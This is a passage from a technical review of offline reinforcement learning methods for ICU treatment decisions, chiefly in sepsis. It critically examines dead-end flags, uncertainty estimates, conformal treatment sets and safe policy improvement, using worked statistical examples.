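Survivors rarely had red flags, but most of the patients who died didn't have them either. Even four hours before death, 78 per cent of the dying patients were in a state without one. Because survivors greatly outnumbered the patients who died, even a low flag rate among survivors could produce many of the warnings. If all the test patients had stayed at least 24 hours, the rates at 24 hours imply that treatments would be flagged for about 34 patients who died and 16 who survived, so roughly one warning in three would be a false alarm.

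Lasting flags were more informative. Only 0.5 per cent of survivors kept a red flag for more than eight hours, whereas about a third of the patients who died had one for a similar time. Fatemi and colleagues also found that 89 per cent of the patients who died had no flag in their first eight hours. They take this to mean that most could still have been saved when they arrived, but a method that fails to flag most patients four hours before they die would probably miss some early dead-ends too.

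### Were safer treatments available?

Fatemi and colleagues compared flagged treatments with the alternatives in 77 survivors and 74 patients who died, all with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag. Estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag, as clinicians sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The treatments given had clearly lower values than the fifth-best of the 25 options, even in survivors. The researchers concluded that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have helped push some patients into dead-ends. Both groups had similar values and organ-failure scores before the flag, which the researchers took as evidence that the groups were not inherently different.

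This evidence is weak. If all 25 treatments were equally good and the estimates differed only by chance, the treatment given would rank outside the top five about 80 per cent of the time. Aligning patients at the moment they cross the same threshold also makes their earlier values look alike. Clinicians may also have increased the doses because they saw patients deteriorating.

A flagged treatment isn't necessarily harmful, either. If a patient has a 30 per cent risk of death under every treatment, all 25 treatments get a red flag although none is worse than the others. The flag rates suggest that this happened often. From 12 hours before the end, the treatments given to dying patients had red flags slightly less often than the states did. Since state flags depend on the median treatment, the method's own estimates don't suggest that clinicians chose unusually dangerous treatments.

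### Treatments given to dying patients

High doses can look deadly because the sickest patients receive them, as Gottesman and colleagues found. Giving no drugs can look deadly too, when clinicians stop treatment because it is no longer helping. Fatemi and colleagues count a record as ending in death even if it stops when staff disconnect life support or the patient asks to end treatment. Their paper reproduces clinical notes for three patients who died, and a possible move to comfort care only appears in all three. The researchers read such notes as confirmation that dead-ends exist. But a decision to withdraw support makes death nearly certain by itself, and the algorithm cannot separate the effect of that decision from the effect of the drugs.

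In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) call this the palliative confounder, because MIMIC-III has no label to show when the goal of care changed. They trained one model to imitate clinicians' doses, then raised the input values for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Sepsis guidelines call for more intensive treatment when lactate rises, but the model's doses fell by about 15 per cent before partly recovering at extreme levels. A second model, which was not given earlier doses and was trained by a different method, increased treatment by about 10 per cent. The imitating model nevertheless scored slightly better in off-policy evaluation, at 65.3 against 63.4.

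Withdrawal of care is a plausible explanation for the falling doses, but Ren and Liao could not confirm it without labels, and the two models differed in several ways. Ren and Liao did not test dead-end discovery, which may be especially prone to this problem because its extra training examples are the last recorded steps of dying patients, when withdrawal is most likely.

### Judging treatments by their worst outcomes

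Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, considered the original method too optimistic because it averages over all possible outcomes. Their networks estimate the full distribution of outcomes and average only the worst fraction α of them, so α = 0.1 covers the worst tenth and α = 1 gives the ordinary average. Killian et al. also added a training penalty that lowers the estimated values of treatments missing from the records.

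When the only outcomes are survival and death, and the estimates are perfect, focusing on the worst outcomes amounts to setting a limit on the risk of death. If a treatment has a 5 per cent risk of death, half of its worst tenth of outcomes are deaths, so the worst-case value of Q_D is −0.5, the threshold Killian and colleagues used. With perfect estimates, their rule at α = 0.1 would therefore flag every treatment with a risk of death of 5 per cent or more. Any better separation of survivors from non-survivors must come from better estimates.

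They tested the method on 6,188 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, checking flagged states rather than flagged treatments. On average, warnings came about ten hours earlier than with the original method. The area under the ROC curve (the probability that a method ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor) rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Using only the penalty or only the full distribution raised it to 0.77.

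The gain in warning time came partly from flagging many more people. These counts follow from the published rates for the test patients:

| Method | Flagged among 167 who died | Flagged among 1,070 survivors | Share of flagged patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 | 118 | 37% |
| New, α = 1 | 97 | 175 | 36% |
| New, α = 0.1 | 152 | 744 | 17% |

At α = 1, the new method flagged 29 more of the patients who died, with almost the same share of false alarms, which is a real improvement. At α = 0.1, it flagged 70 per cent of survivors. A flagged patient then had a 17 per cent risk of death, compared with 13.5 per cent for all test patients, so a flag gave the clinician very little information about the patient's risk.

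### Pruning the list before choosing

Removing treatments can also make it easier to learn which of the rest is best. Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) removed treatments for this purpose in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*. Survival is known only at the end of a stay, so they added more frequent signals, namely changes in lactate and in SOFA, a score of organ failure. Because these signals predict survival imperfectly, they used them only to decide which treatments to keep.

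The algorithm estimates a separate value for each signal and for survival. It then draws many random weightings of these values and selects a treatment at random for each weighting, favouring those with high values. It removes the treatments it never selects. A second algorithm learns from survival alone and recommends one of the remaining treatments. The final policy is therefore not set-valued, although the shortened list could serve as a set.

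Shirali and colleagues applied this to 20,912 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III:

| Pruning | Treatments left of 25 | Clinician's treatment still listed | Estimated policy value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 19.7 | 94.7% | 32 ± 12 |
| Moderate | 11.6 | 83.3% | 41 ± 15 |
| Strict | 4.1 | 49.4% | 66 ± 19 |

Random lists of the same sizes would include the clinician's treatment about 79, 46 and 16 per cent of the time. The pruned lists include it much more often, but a list of the most common treatments would also beat chance. The clinicians' value was 51.9. Only strict pruning exceeded it, by less than one standard error, and it removed the clinician's treatment in half of the cases.

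The method may prune a treatment that isn't dangerous but is slightly worse than another on every measure, though a near-optimal set would keep it. It mostly removed extreme doses and combinations such as little fluid with a lot of vasopressor, but a clinician may well want that combination for a patient with surplus fluid.

A more recent system does warn about drugs, specifically antimicrobials that are essential in sepsis but can damage the kidneys. *Safety-aware explainable deep reinforcement learning for nephrotoxic medication management in critical care* (2026) describes how the system predicts eight final outcomes for each drug, including death, dialysis and septic shock. The system values benefits and harms separately, which could show a clinician why it advises against a drug. The area under the ROC curve was 0.85 for death in intensive care, 0.92 for dialysis and 0.84 for septic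 shock. These figures measure how well the system predicts outcomes such as dialysis. They don't show whether avoiding a drug would prevent those outcomes. If clinicians already avoid these drugs in patients with failing kidneys, the records will make the drugs look safer than they are.

### How much data does a warning need?

Ruling out a very harmful treatment can take far fewer patients than finding the best one. If eight of ten patients die after a treatment, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the risk of death runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, well above the red threshold of 25 per cent. Distinguishing two treatments whose survival rates differ by two percentage points can take well over a thousand patients on each. Killian told MIT News more generally that learning what to avoid requires less data. Ruling out a treatment this way assumes that it caused the deaths.

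Microsoft states that dead-end discovery provably needs exponentially less data than standard methods. The argument in the 2021 paper is narrower and applies when the algorithm stores a separate value, Q_D, for every combination of state and treatment and starts each one at −1. In that case, only the values of treatments that are certain to lead to a dead-end have to be accurate. The sepsis experiment used neural networks instead, and flagged risks of 25 per cent as well as certain dead-ends.

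Starting at −1 also flags every untried treatment. If both values start at zero instead, an untried treatment looks harmless according to Q_D and hopeless according to Q_R. Because the two values disagree, the treatment gets no flag and stays on the list. Neural networks extrapolate from other patients and treatments, so they may or may not flag an untried treatment. The penalty that Killian and colleagues added makes a flag more likely.

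Treatments with only a few recorded cases are hardly easier to judge. If one of three patients died, the confidence interval for the death rate runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. If all of ten patients survived, the upper limit is 31 per cent, still above the red threshold, and it would take 13 survivors out of 13 to bring it below. The distributions of Killian and colleagues don't solve this, because they describe how much outcomes vary between patients, not how few patients the estimate is based on. A treatment may have no flag because hundreds of patients have survived it or because almost nobody has received it.

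## How does statistical confidence decide which treatments are shown?

A policy can drop a treatment only if the records give strong evidence that another is better. This rule takes into account the uncertainty of each estimate, whereas near-optimal margins and red flags do not account for how many patients an estimate is based on. Under this rule, treatments with little data tend to stay on the list. Published methods differ greatly in how much evidence they require.

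### Accepted, rejected and unobserved treatments

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, divided the treatments in each state into three groups: accepted, rejected and unobserved. They used 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, which contained 335,703 four-hour steps. They sorted the steps into 200 states and defined 30 actions from five levels of fluid and six of vasopressor. Discharge scored +1 and death −1. The method then works as follows:

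1. Draw a new set of patients at random from the records, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Learn the values of all 30 actions in all 200 states from this new set.
3. Repeat until each action in each state has 100 estimated values. (Statisticians call this resampling the bootstrap.)
4. Recommend the action with the highest value, and compare its 100 values with those of each alternative, using a rank-sum test. Reject the alternative if its values are lower with 99 per cent confidence, after a correction for the number of comparisons. Otherwise accept it.

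Actions that no clinician took in a state count as unobserved. In one state, the policy recommended no vasopressor and between 500 and 960 mL of fluid, and it accepted every alternative that was not significantly worse. Across all records, it rejected 69.9 per cent of the treatments that clinicians had given.

That figure is much less damning than it looks, because the test treats the 100 values as independent observations although they all come from the same patients. Researchers can generate as many values as they like, and with enough of them the test will detect any difference between two estimates, however small. Suppose two treatments are equally good and their estimates have the same standard error (the typical size of a chance error). One estimate will be higher by luck, and the test may then reject the other treatment. A rough calculation gives these results:

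| Resampled data sets | Gap that leads to rejection | Chance of rejecting one of two equally good treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 standard errors | 44% |
| 100 | 0.5 standard errors | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 standard errors | 91% |

Assuming normally distributed errors and a correction for 29 comparisons, a conventional test at the same confidence level would require a gap of about 4.8 standard errors. It would reject one of two equal treatments less than once in a thousand times. Liu and colleagues used 100 resampled data sets, so a 99 per cent confidence level does not mean the records show that the clinicians' choice is worse. It would be better to report the share of resampled data sets in which the alternative beats the recommended treatment. More resampling would make that share more precise without pushing it towards zero.

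Resampling can also hide the uncertainty of a very small sample. If only three patients received a treatment in their last block and all three went home, every resampled data set that includes any of them gives the treatment a perfect value.

The choice of reward also affects which treatments are rejected. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for any fall in the patient's predicted risk of death during a block, the share of rejected clinician treatments fell to 64.0 per cent, so some judgements that had passed the 99 per cent test changed. The average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 mL.

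Resampling also does not reveal a bias that runs through all the records. The estimated value of always giving the least fluid and no vasopressor did not differ significantly from that of the clinicians' own policy, which is hard to believe for patients in septic shock. Liu and colleagues describe a likely cause. If a state mixes very sick patients with healthier ones who received less treatment and did better, the algorithm favours less treatment for all of them. When forming the states, they gave more weight to readings related to treatment and outcome, which made each state more uniform but did not remove all the mixing.

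### When models disagree

Uncertainty about a treatment can come from too little data or from the patient's unpredictable response. Researchers call the first epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, and the second aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not reduce. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, proposed a way to measure them separately. Their model predicts a distribution of total rewards for each treatment, described by quantiles that run from the worst outcomes to the best. It also considers many plausible versions of itself, each with slightly different parameters. The two measures are

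epistemic = E_i[Var_θ(y_i)]

aleatoric = Var_i[E_θ(y_i)]

y_i is the i-th quantile and θ stands for the parameters. The first measure is how much the versions disagree about each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The second is how far apart the quantiles are after averaging each one over the versions.

Suppose two versions each predict three quantiles. If both versions predict 20, 60 and 100, the epistemic uncertainty is zero and the aleatoric uncertainty is about 1,067. If one version predicts 40 for every quantile and the other predicts 80, the epistemic uncertainty is 400 and the aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The average prediction is 60 in both cases, so an ordinary action value would be the same.

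Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the estimate. A patient with an even chance of survival has very high aleatoric uncertainty even if the records contain thousands of similar patients. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians watch such a patient closely but give little weight to a recommendation with high epistemic uncertainty.

The researchers first tested the measures on simple grid puzzles. Epistemic uncertainty was high in a square from which they had removed nearly all the recorded moves, and aleatoric uncertainty was high where a random wind could blow the agent off a cliff. They then applied the method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, with 752 states and 25 actions. States with fewer visits had higher epistemic uncertainty. According to the paper's text, these are visits in the patient records, but according to a figure caption, they are visits in simulated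 stays under the learned policy. Only visits in the patient records would show directly that uncertainty rises when there is less data. The researchers sketched a display with a confidence score and a forecast of how variable the outcome would be, but set no threshold for withholding a recommendation.

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, used disagreement to change the recommendation itself. They worked with hourly decisions in MIMIC-III and only nine actions, so that each had a reasonable number of cases. They trained 25 networks on different resampled sets of patients, each much smaller than the full data. Every network predicted a distribution of outcomes for each treatment, and the average distance between these distributions and the combined prediction gave the model uncertainty.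 Each treatment then received a preference score:

score = β × value share + (1 − β) × clinician share − λ × model uncertainty

The value shares are the action values converted into positive numbers that add up to one. The clinician share is the estimated probability that a clinician would give the treatment. The user chooses β, the weight on the algorithm relative to past clinicians, and λ, the penalty for uncertainty.

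Suppose β is 0.5, a vasopressor has a value share of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.3, and fluid has a value share of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.1. Clinicians give each treatment 30 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, the vasopressor scores 0.40 and fluid scores 0.35. If λ is 0.5, the scores become 0.25 and 0.30, and the recommendation changes to fluid. The system can therefore switch to a treatment with less uncertainty, but it never defers because it always picks the highest score.

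Model uncertainty rose as patients approached death and fell as survivors approached discharge. It was also higher for combinations of readings that were rare in the data. Nanayakkara and colleagues attribute the rise near death to the rarity of such states and to the many ways septic patients can deteriorate. The spread of predicted outcomes instead dropped sharply near death, so a single measure of uncertainty would have obscured the two trends.

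Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all 25 learned from the same incomplete records and could make the same mistake. They consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas clinicians had given vasopressors only about 40 per cent of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. The recommendations stayed similar when the researchers required a minimum share of the networks to agree. The researchers suggest that the networks and clinicians may differ because the data do not record decisions to withdraw care. The same gap affects dead-end discovery.

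### Comparing the best lower bound with every upper bound

The greatest-lower-bound method of Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, for one-off decisions, builds a set with a coverage guarantee. It calculates a lower bound ℓ(x, a) and an upper bound u(x, a) on the average outcome of each treatment a for patients with characteristics x. It then finds the highest of the lower bounds and keeps every treatment whose upper bound reaches it:

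C(x) = {a : u(x, a) ≥ max_b ℓ(x, b)}

The example below has three treatments and uses 90 per cent confidence intervals for survival:

| Treatment | Similar patients | Survived | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fluid dose | 400 | 80% | 76.7–83.3% | Kept |
| Low-dose norepinephrine | 50 | 74% | 63.8–84.2% | Kept |
| Large fluid dose | 400 | 70% | 66.2–73.8% | Dropped |

The small fluid dose has the highest lower bound on survival, 76.7 per cent. The greatest-lower-bound rule keeps norepinephrine, whose survival rate might be higher than that, and drops the large fluid dose, whose rate almost certainly isn't. A 5 per cent margin would have dropped norepinephrine as well, because its observed survival rate of 74 per cent is below 95 per cent of the small fluid dose's 80 per cent. If 1,000 patients had received norepinephrine with the same survival rate, its interval would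 run from 71.7 to 76.3 per cent. That is entirely below 76.7, so the greatest-lower-bound rule would drop it too.

The set can leave out the best treatment only if the highest lower bound is above its treatment's true average or the best treatment's upper bound is below its true average. Each error has a probability of at most 5 per cent, so the set contains a best treatment at least 90 per cent of the time. This holds for patients with any given characteristics, as long as the bounds are valid for them.

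The first of those probabilities needs care, because picking the highest of many lower bounds favours treatments whose bounds are too high by chance. With 25 treatments and independent errors, the probability that at least one lower bound is too high is 72 per cent. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues therefore say that the treatment with the highest lower bound may have to be chosen using different data from those used to calculate the bounds.

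The rule is much more cautious than the rank-sum test. For two equally precise estimates, the 90 per cent intervals stop overlapping when the gap between them reaches about 3.3 standard errors, compared with 0.5 for the test with 100 resampled data sets. Under the rule, a treatment nobody has received always stays in the set, because its survival rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. A hospital that did not want to display such a treatment would need a separate minimum number of cases.

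### Setting a threshold from past cases

Valid bounds can be hard to calculate, particularly for flexible machine-learning models. Conformal prediction avoids them by using past cases to set a threshold. Suppose a model diagnoses patients, and doctors have confirmed the diagnoses of 99 patients whom the model did not train on. The model scores each patient's correct diagnosis, with a higher score meaning a worse fit. For 90 per cent coverage, the threshold is the 90th lowest of these 99 scores, and the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis that scores no higher. If the new patient comes from the same population, the score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling at or below the threshold. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces larger sets.

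This guarantee holds on average across patients, so it can fail for a rare group. Treatments pose a further problem, because the records show how a patient fared after the treatment received, but not how the same patient would have fared after the others. So the correct answer, the best treatment, is unknown for each of the 99 patients.

Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues fill the gap with an estimate. They divide the data into three parts:

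1. On the first part, train any algorithm that recommends a single treatment. Its recommendations will serve as the missing labels.
2. On the second part, estimate the average outcome of each treatment. A treatment's score is the estimated outcome of its best rival minus its own.
3. On the third part, score the recommended treatment for each patient and set the threshold from those scores.

In the three-treatment example, the scores in percentage points are −6 for the small fluid dose, 6 for norepinephrine and 10 for the large fluid dose. A threshold of 7 would keep the first two.

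The estimated labels can make the policy overconfident. In the extreme case, the labels always match the treatment with the highest estimated outcome, so all the calibration scores and the threshold are negative. About 90 per cent of new patients then get exactly one treatment, and the other 10 per cent get an empty set, which counts as deferral. These proportions would be the same whether the estimates came from a hundred patients or a million.

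To counter this, the method replaces a proportion r of the labels with randomly chosen treatments. These usually have higher scores, so they raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues proved that coverage reaches the target once r is large enough, provided that random treatments tend to score higher than both the estimated labels and the true best treatments. But the r required can't be calculated, because it depends on the unknown best treatments. Under those conditions, only r = 1, which makes every label random, is certain to be enough. With a 90 per cent target, each set then includes a randomly chosen treatment 90 per cent of the time, so the sets contain an average of 3.6 treatments out of four. The researchers instead suggest choosing r to maximise the policy's estimated value, but this gives up the coverage guarantee.

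### Results for simulated, fertility and trauma patients

In a simulation, Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues knew the best treatments and could check the sets. They generated 10,000 training patients and 5,000 test patients, with four treatments. For nearly two thirds of the patients, the first two treatments were equally good and better than the rest. For the others, the third treatment was best. A perfect policy would therefore return 1.64 treatments on average. The target coverage was 90 per cent:

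| Method | Exactly right when two tie | Exactly right when one is best | Average set size | Contains a best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong single-treatment policy | 0% | 99% | 1.00 | 96% |
| Conformal, strong policy's labels | 70% | 99% | 1.49 | 97% |
| The same with 10% random labels | 84% | 97% | 1.63 | 98% |
| Conformal, weak policy's labels | 0% | 29% | 3.45 | 100% |
| Greatest lower bound, linear model | 81% | 100% | 1.62 | 97% |
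| Greatest lower bound, random forest | 31% | 18% | 2.64 | 100% |

The strong policy exceeded the coverage target even when it recommended a single treatment, because a set needs to contain only one of the tied best treatments to count as covering the patient. The sets also showed when two treatments were equally good, and the random labels helped them do so. The weak policy on its own recommended a best treatment for only 35 per cent of patients. The conformal method raised this to 100 per cent, mainly by returning nearly the whole list of treatments.

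The two greatest-lower-bound rows come from the same simulated patients, but the random forest returned one more treatment on average than the linear model. The linear model's bounds are narrow because it assumes a simple relationship between patient characteristics and outcomes. That assumption suited this simulation, in which a straight line separated the two groups of patients, but the bounds could be much too narrow for real patients who do not fit it.

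The same paper applied conformal sets to hormone doses in 18,538 cycles of ovarian stimulation for in-vitro fertilisation. For most patients, the set contained several of the six possible doses. As the researchers lowered the share of random labels from 60 per cent to zero, the sets stopped including the high doses but consistently kept the middle ones.

The trauma study concerned whether to give an accident victim a massive blood transfusion. The researchers trained several policies on 32,480 records and chose the greatest-lower-bound method with a linear model. It deferred for 15 per cent of 6,679 test patients, or about 1,000 people. With only two options, a policy must either name one or defer. The test records contained no outcomes, so nobody could check whether the policy deferred on the right patients. In a separate part of the training data, all the policies had similar estimated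 values, close to that of the clinicians.

### Sets of ventilator settings, outcomes and diagnoses

Researchers can avoid the missing labels by calibrating on what clinicians did, but the guarantee then concerns clinicians' choices. Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2024), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Mechanical Ventilation Treatment*, did this for 29,270 patients on breathing machines in MIMIC-IV. Their policy chooses among 343 combinations of breath volume, oxygen level and the pressure kept in the lungs between breaths. One network estimates the value of each combination, and another estimates how likely clinicians are to choose it. The researchers set a minimum for this probability using clinicians' choices in a separate group of patients. The best-performing version aimed to include the clinician's choice 85 per cent of the time.

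This calibration shows which settings are common, not which are best for the patient. The policy outputs only the setting with the highest estimated value in the set, so the clinician does not see the set itself. If no combination reaches the minimum probability, the policy picks the one with the highest estimated value from all 343. This is the opposite of deferral, because the policy drops its restriction when no setting is clearly usual for such a patient. Eghbali and colleagues estimated 90-day survival at 83.9 per cent under their policy and 74.9 per cent under the clinicians', but this comparison tests the single recommended setting, not the sets.

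Another approach predicts a set of possible outcomes for each treatment and picks the treatment whose worst plausible outcome is best. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, show why it isn't enough for each treatment's set to contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time. If five treatments have sets that are wrong for different tenths of the patients, and a wrong set always makes its treatment look best, the policy will rely on a wrong set for half of all patients. Choosing the treatment with the highest lower bound can lead to the same kind of selection error.

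Zheng and Jin instead guarantee coverage for the treatment that the policy picks. Their method first fixes the policy using one part of the data. It then adjusts the outcome sets using another part, where it includes only patients who received the treatment the policy would pick and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. The guarantee assumes that the researcher knows how likely each patient was to receive each treatment, but these probabilities have to be estimated when the data come from hospital records. They tested the method in simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment.

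Coverage also counts harmless and dangerous errors equally. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) addresses this for medical images. A model returns a set of possible diagnoses, and a rule turns the set into an action. Li and Yu penalise sets that would lead to a harmful action for a severe case, such as routine follow-up for a melanoma, then test on separate data whether such errors stay below a chosen limit.

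For chest radiographs from a COVID-19 data set, harmful actions fell from 4.68 to 0.54 per cent of severe cases. The average penalty for the actions, on a scale that clinicians helped to specify, tripled from 0.39 to 1.18 because the policy became more cautious. The method certified an overall error limit of 5 per cent for the radiographs and for a set of skin images, but could not certify a limit of 1 per cent for any of its three image collections. It also did not certify the 5 per cent limit for one rare skin cancer, although there were no errors in the 42 calibration cases for that cancer.

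A similar check could suit intensive care, where missing a vasopressor may matter more than giving slightly too much fluid. But measuring a treatment's harm requires estimating what would have happened without it, whereas doctors can confirm a diagnosis afterwards.

### From one decision to a whole stay

The guarantees differ in what they promise and in how many decisions they cover:

| Method | Promise | Decisions covered |
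|---|---|---|
| Greatest lower bound | The set contains a best treatment | One |
| Conformal treatment sets | The set contains a best treatment, given enough random labels | One |
| Ventilation sets | The set contains the clinician's choice | Each block separately |
| Outcome sets | The chosen treatment's outcome is in its set | One |
| Harm-constrained sets | Errors in diagnosis and action stay within limits | One |

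The resampling and ensemble methods for sepsis do handle sequences of decisions, but they offer no coverage guarantee.

A statistical guarantee for one decision becomes much weaker when applied to a whole stay. If each set has a 90 per cent chance of containing a best treatment, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 18 sets in a 72-hour stay contain one is only 15 per cent. Guaranteeing 90 per cent for the whole stay without assuming independence would require each set to have about 99.4 per cent coverage, which would make the sets larger. Which treatment is best also depends on which treatments are chosen later. The greatest-lower-bound and conformal treatment sets do not account for a clinician picking a weaker option from a later set. Tang and colleagues designed their worst-case values to solve this problem.

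Conformal methods have a more basic problem, because they assume that the calibration cases and the new case are interchangeable. Successive blocks from one patient resemble each other, so the 23,605 calibration blocks in the ventilation study, which came from 2,927 patients, contain less information than 23,605 independent blocks would. Once a policy changes treatment, patients also reach different states from those in the records, so a threshold calibrated on the records may no longer be valid.

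Reweighting can correct for the change of policy in principle, but the weights multiply at each decision. If clinicians had a 50 per cent chance of giving the new policy's treatment in every block, a patient who matched it for all 18 blocks would count as about 262,000 patients. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, try to avoid this by using the observed rewards for only a few steps and predicting the rest with a learned model. They draw calibration cases at random from all the stored steps to reduce the dependence between successive steps, and favour cases that resemble the new situation.

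Gan and colleagues' method produces an interval for the total reward of a policy chosen in advance. A clinician could use the interval to judge how a patient might fare under that policy, but not to decide which treatments to include in a set at each decision. The coverage is approximate and depends on how accurate the model and the weights are. Gan and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill.

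## When are there too few similar patients to recommend anything?

A set built from confidence bounds keeps even treatments that nobody has received. A simpler approach is to set a minimum number of similar patients, N, and keep clinicians' usual practice wherever the records contain fewer. This works for both repeated and one-off decisions. Its guarantee applies to the policy as a whole. With high probability, patients will do at most slightly worse than they did under the clinicians who produced the records.

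### Copying clinicians where the records run out

Researchers call this aim safe policy improvement. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposed a method called SPIBB. If a treatment has fewer than N recorded cases in a state, the policy gives it exactly as often as clinicians did. The remaining probability goes to whichever of the other treatments has the highest estimated value.

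Suppose 500 similar patients had one decision left, and N is 50:

| Treatment | Patients | Survived | Clinicians' share | SPIBB's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fluid dose | 250 | 78% | 50% | 0% |
| Moderate fluid dose | 100 | 85% | 20% | 98% |
| Low-dose norepinephrine | 140 | 75% | 28% | 0% |
| Large fluid dose with norepinephrine | 10 | 100% | 2% | 2% |

An ordinary algorithm would always choose the large fluid dose with norepinephrine, because all ten patients who received it survived. But ten patients are too few to show that the combination is better than the moderate fluid dose. SPIBB leaves the probability of choosing the combination at 2 per cent and moves the remaining probability to the moderate dose.

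Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a simulated grid of 25 squares, repeating the experiment 100,000 times with new data. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the original policy on average, but its worst 1 per cent of runs did far worse than that policy, sometimes even with a lot of data. The original policy took some actions so rarely that even large data sets contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky result could mislead the algorithm. With N at 20, SPIBB was safe even in its worst runs and came close to the best possible policy on large data sets. In other simulated problems, SPIBB was too cautious when the data set was small and the original policy was poor, but only SPIBB and a close variant stayed safe when the original policy was very good.

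SPIBB is awkward to use on a ward, because a clinician can't sensibly follow advice to give a treatment 2 per cent of the time. It also requires the true probabilities with which clinicians choose each treatment, which nobody knows. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes estimated these probabilities from the data, proved that a safety guarantee still holds, and found little loss of performance in their tests.

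A strict cutoff also makes a large distinction between 49 similar patients and 50. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the cutoff with a sliding limit that lets the policy depart further from usual practice as the estimates become more certain. However, *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) notes that the guarantee for this version relies on an assumption that rarely holds.

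### Decision points in the treatment of low blood pressure

A policy doesn't have to recommend a treatment at most moments of a stay. In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) argued that records can support a recommendation only where clinicians treated similar patients differently. They studied hypotension (low blood pressure) in intensive care, with four options: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both.

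The researchers first trained a model to predict what clinicians would do, and used it to learn which readings should count most when comparing patients. They then allowed a treatment in a given state only if at least 20 close neighbours had received it. A state with two or more allowed treatments was a decision point. Finally, they grouped the decision points into 33 clusters and learned one recommendation for each, which a clinician could check by hand. (Comparing patients this way has a weakness, because two patients whom clinicians would treat alike may still respond differently.)

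Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, refined the method with feedback from clinicians. They considered only moments when mean arterial pressure was below 65 mm Hg, and reduced 102,844 of these to 19 decision regions. Elsewhere, the policy followed usual practice. Both versions scored better than clinicians in off-policy evaluation:

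| Version | Clinicians' score | Learned policies' scores | Effective sample, learned policies | Effective sample, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −1.11 | −0.94 to −0.93 | 1,895 to 1,945 | 3,884 |
| 2022 | −0.67 | −0.48 to −0.30 | 705 to 785 | 1,000 |

The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients whose records contribute to an estimate. It stayed high because the policies rarely departed from what clinicians did, whereas Gottesman and colleagues had only 25 usable patients in their 2018 evaluation.

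The 2022 version summarises everything during a visit to a region as one action. A patient who received fluids and later a vasopressor counts as having received both. Patients who stay in a region longer are more likely to get this label, so the estimated effect of giving both may partly reflect slow recovery.

### The rule of Decision Points RL

Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, turned the idea into a method with an explicit deferral and a safety guarantee. (The conference version, Sharma and colleagues (2025), has the same title and keeps the same approach.) Their method, Decision Points RL, can recommend treatment a in state s only if

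n(s, a) ≥ N and Q̂(s, a) ≥ V̂(s)

Here n(s, a) is the number of recorded cases of treatment a in state s. Q̂(s, a) is the average outcome after treatment a followed by clinicians' usual care, and V̂(s) is the average outcome in state s under usual care throughout. If no treatment passes both tests, the policy defers.

In the state above, 395 of the 500 patients survived, so the clinicians' average is 79 per cent:

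| Treatment | At least 50 patients? | At least 79% survived? | Can the policy recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fluid dose | Yes | No | No |
| Moderate fluid dose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low-dose norepinephrine | Yes | No | No |
| Large fluid dose with norepinephrine | No | Yes | No |

The policy recommends the moderate fluid dose. If N were 120, that dose would fail as well and the policy would defer, even though there is plenty of data on the small fluid dose and on norepinephrine.

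When several treatments pass, the policy still names only one. For a limited number of distinct states, it plans for the later decision points that a patient may reach. For continuous readings, it picks the treatment with the highest average outcome, assuming usual care from then on. The treatments that pass could be offered to the clinician as a set, but Sharma and colleagues do not use them that way.

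Under this rule, the policy defers only if every treatment that reaches the clinicians' average is too rare. At least one treatment always reaches that average, because it is a weighted average of the results of the treatments they gave. If two treatments are equally good and hundreds of patients received each, the policy still recommends whichever did better by luck. In the example, the moderate dose beats the average by six percentage points, but the standard error of its survival rate is 3.6 points, so even that advantage is uncertain. A recommendation can also repeat usual practice, because if all clinicians gave the same treatment, that treatment equals the average and passes.

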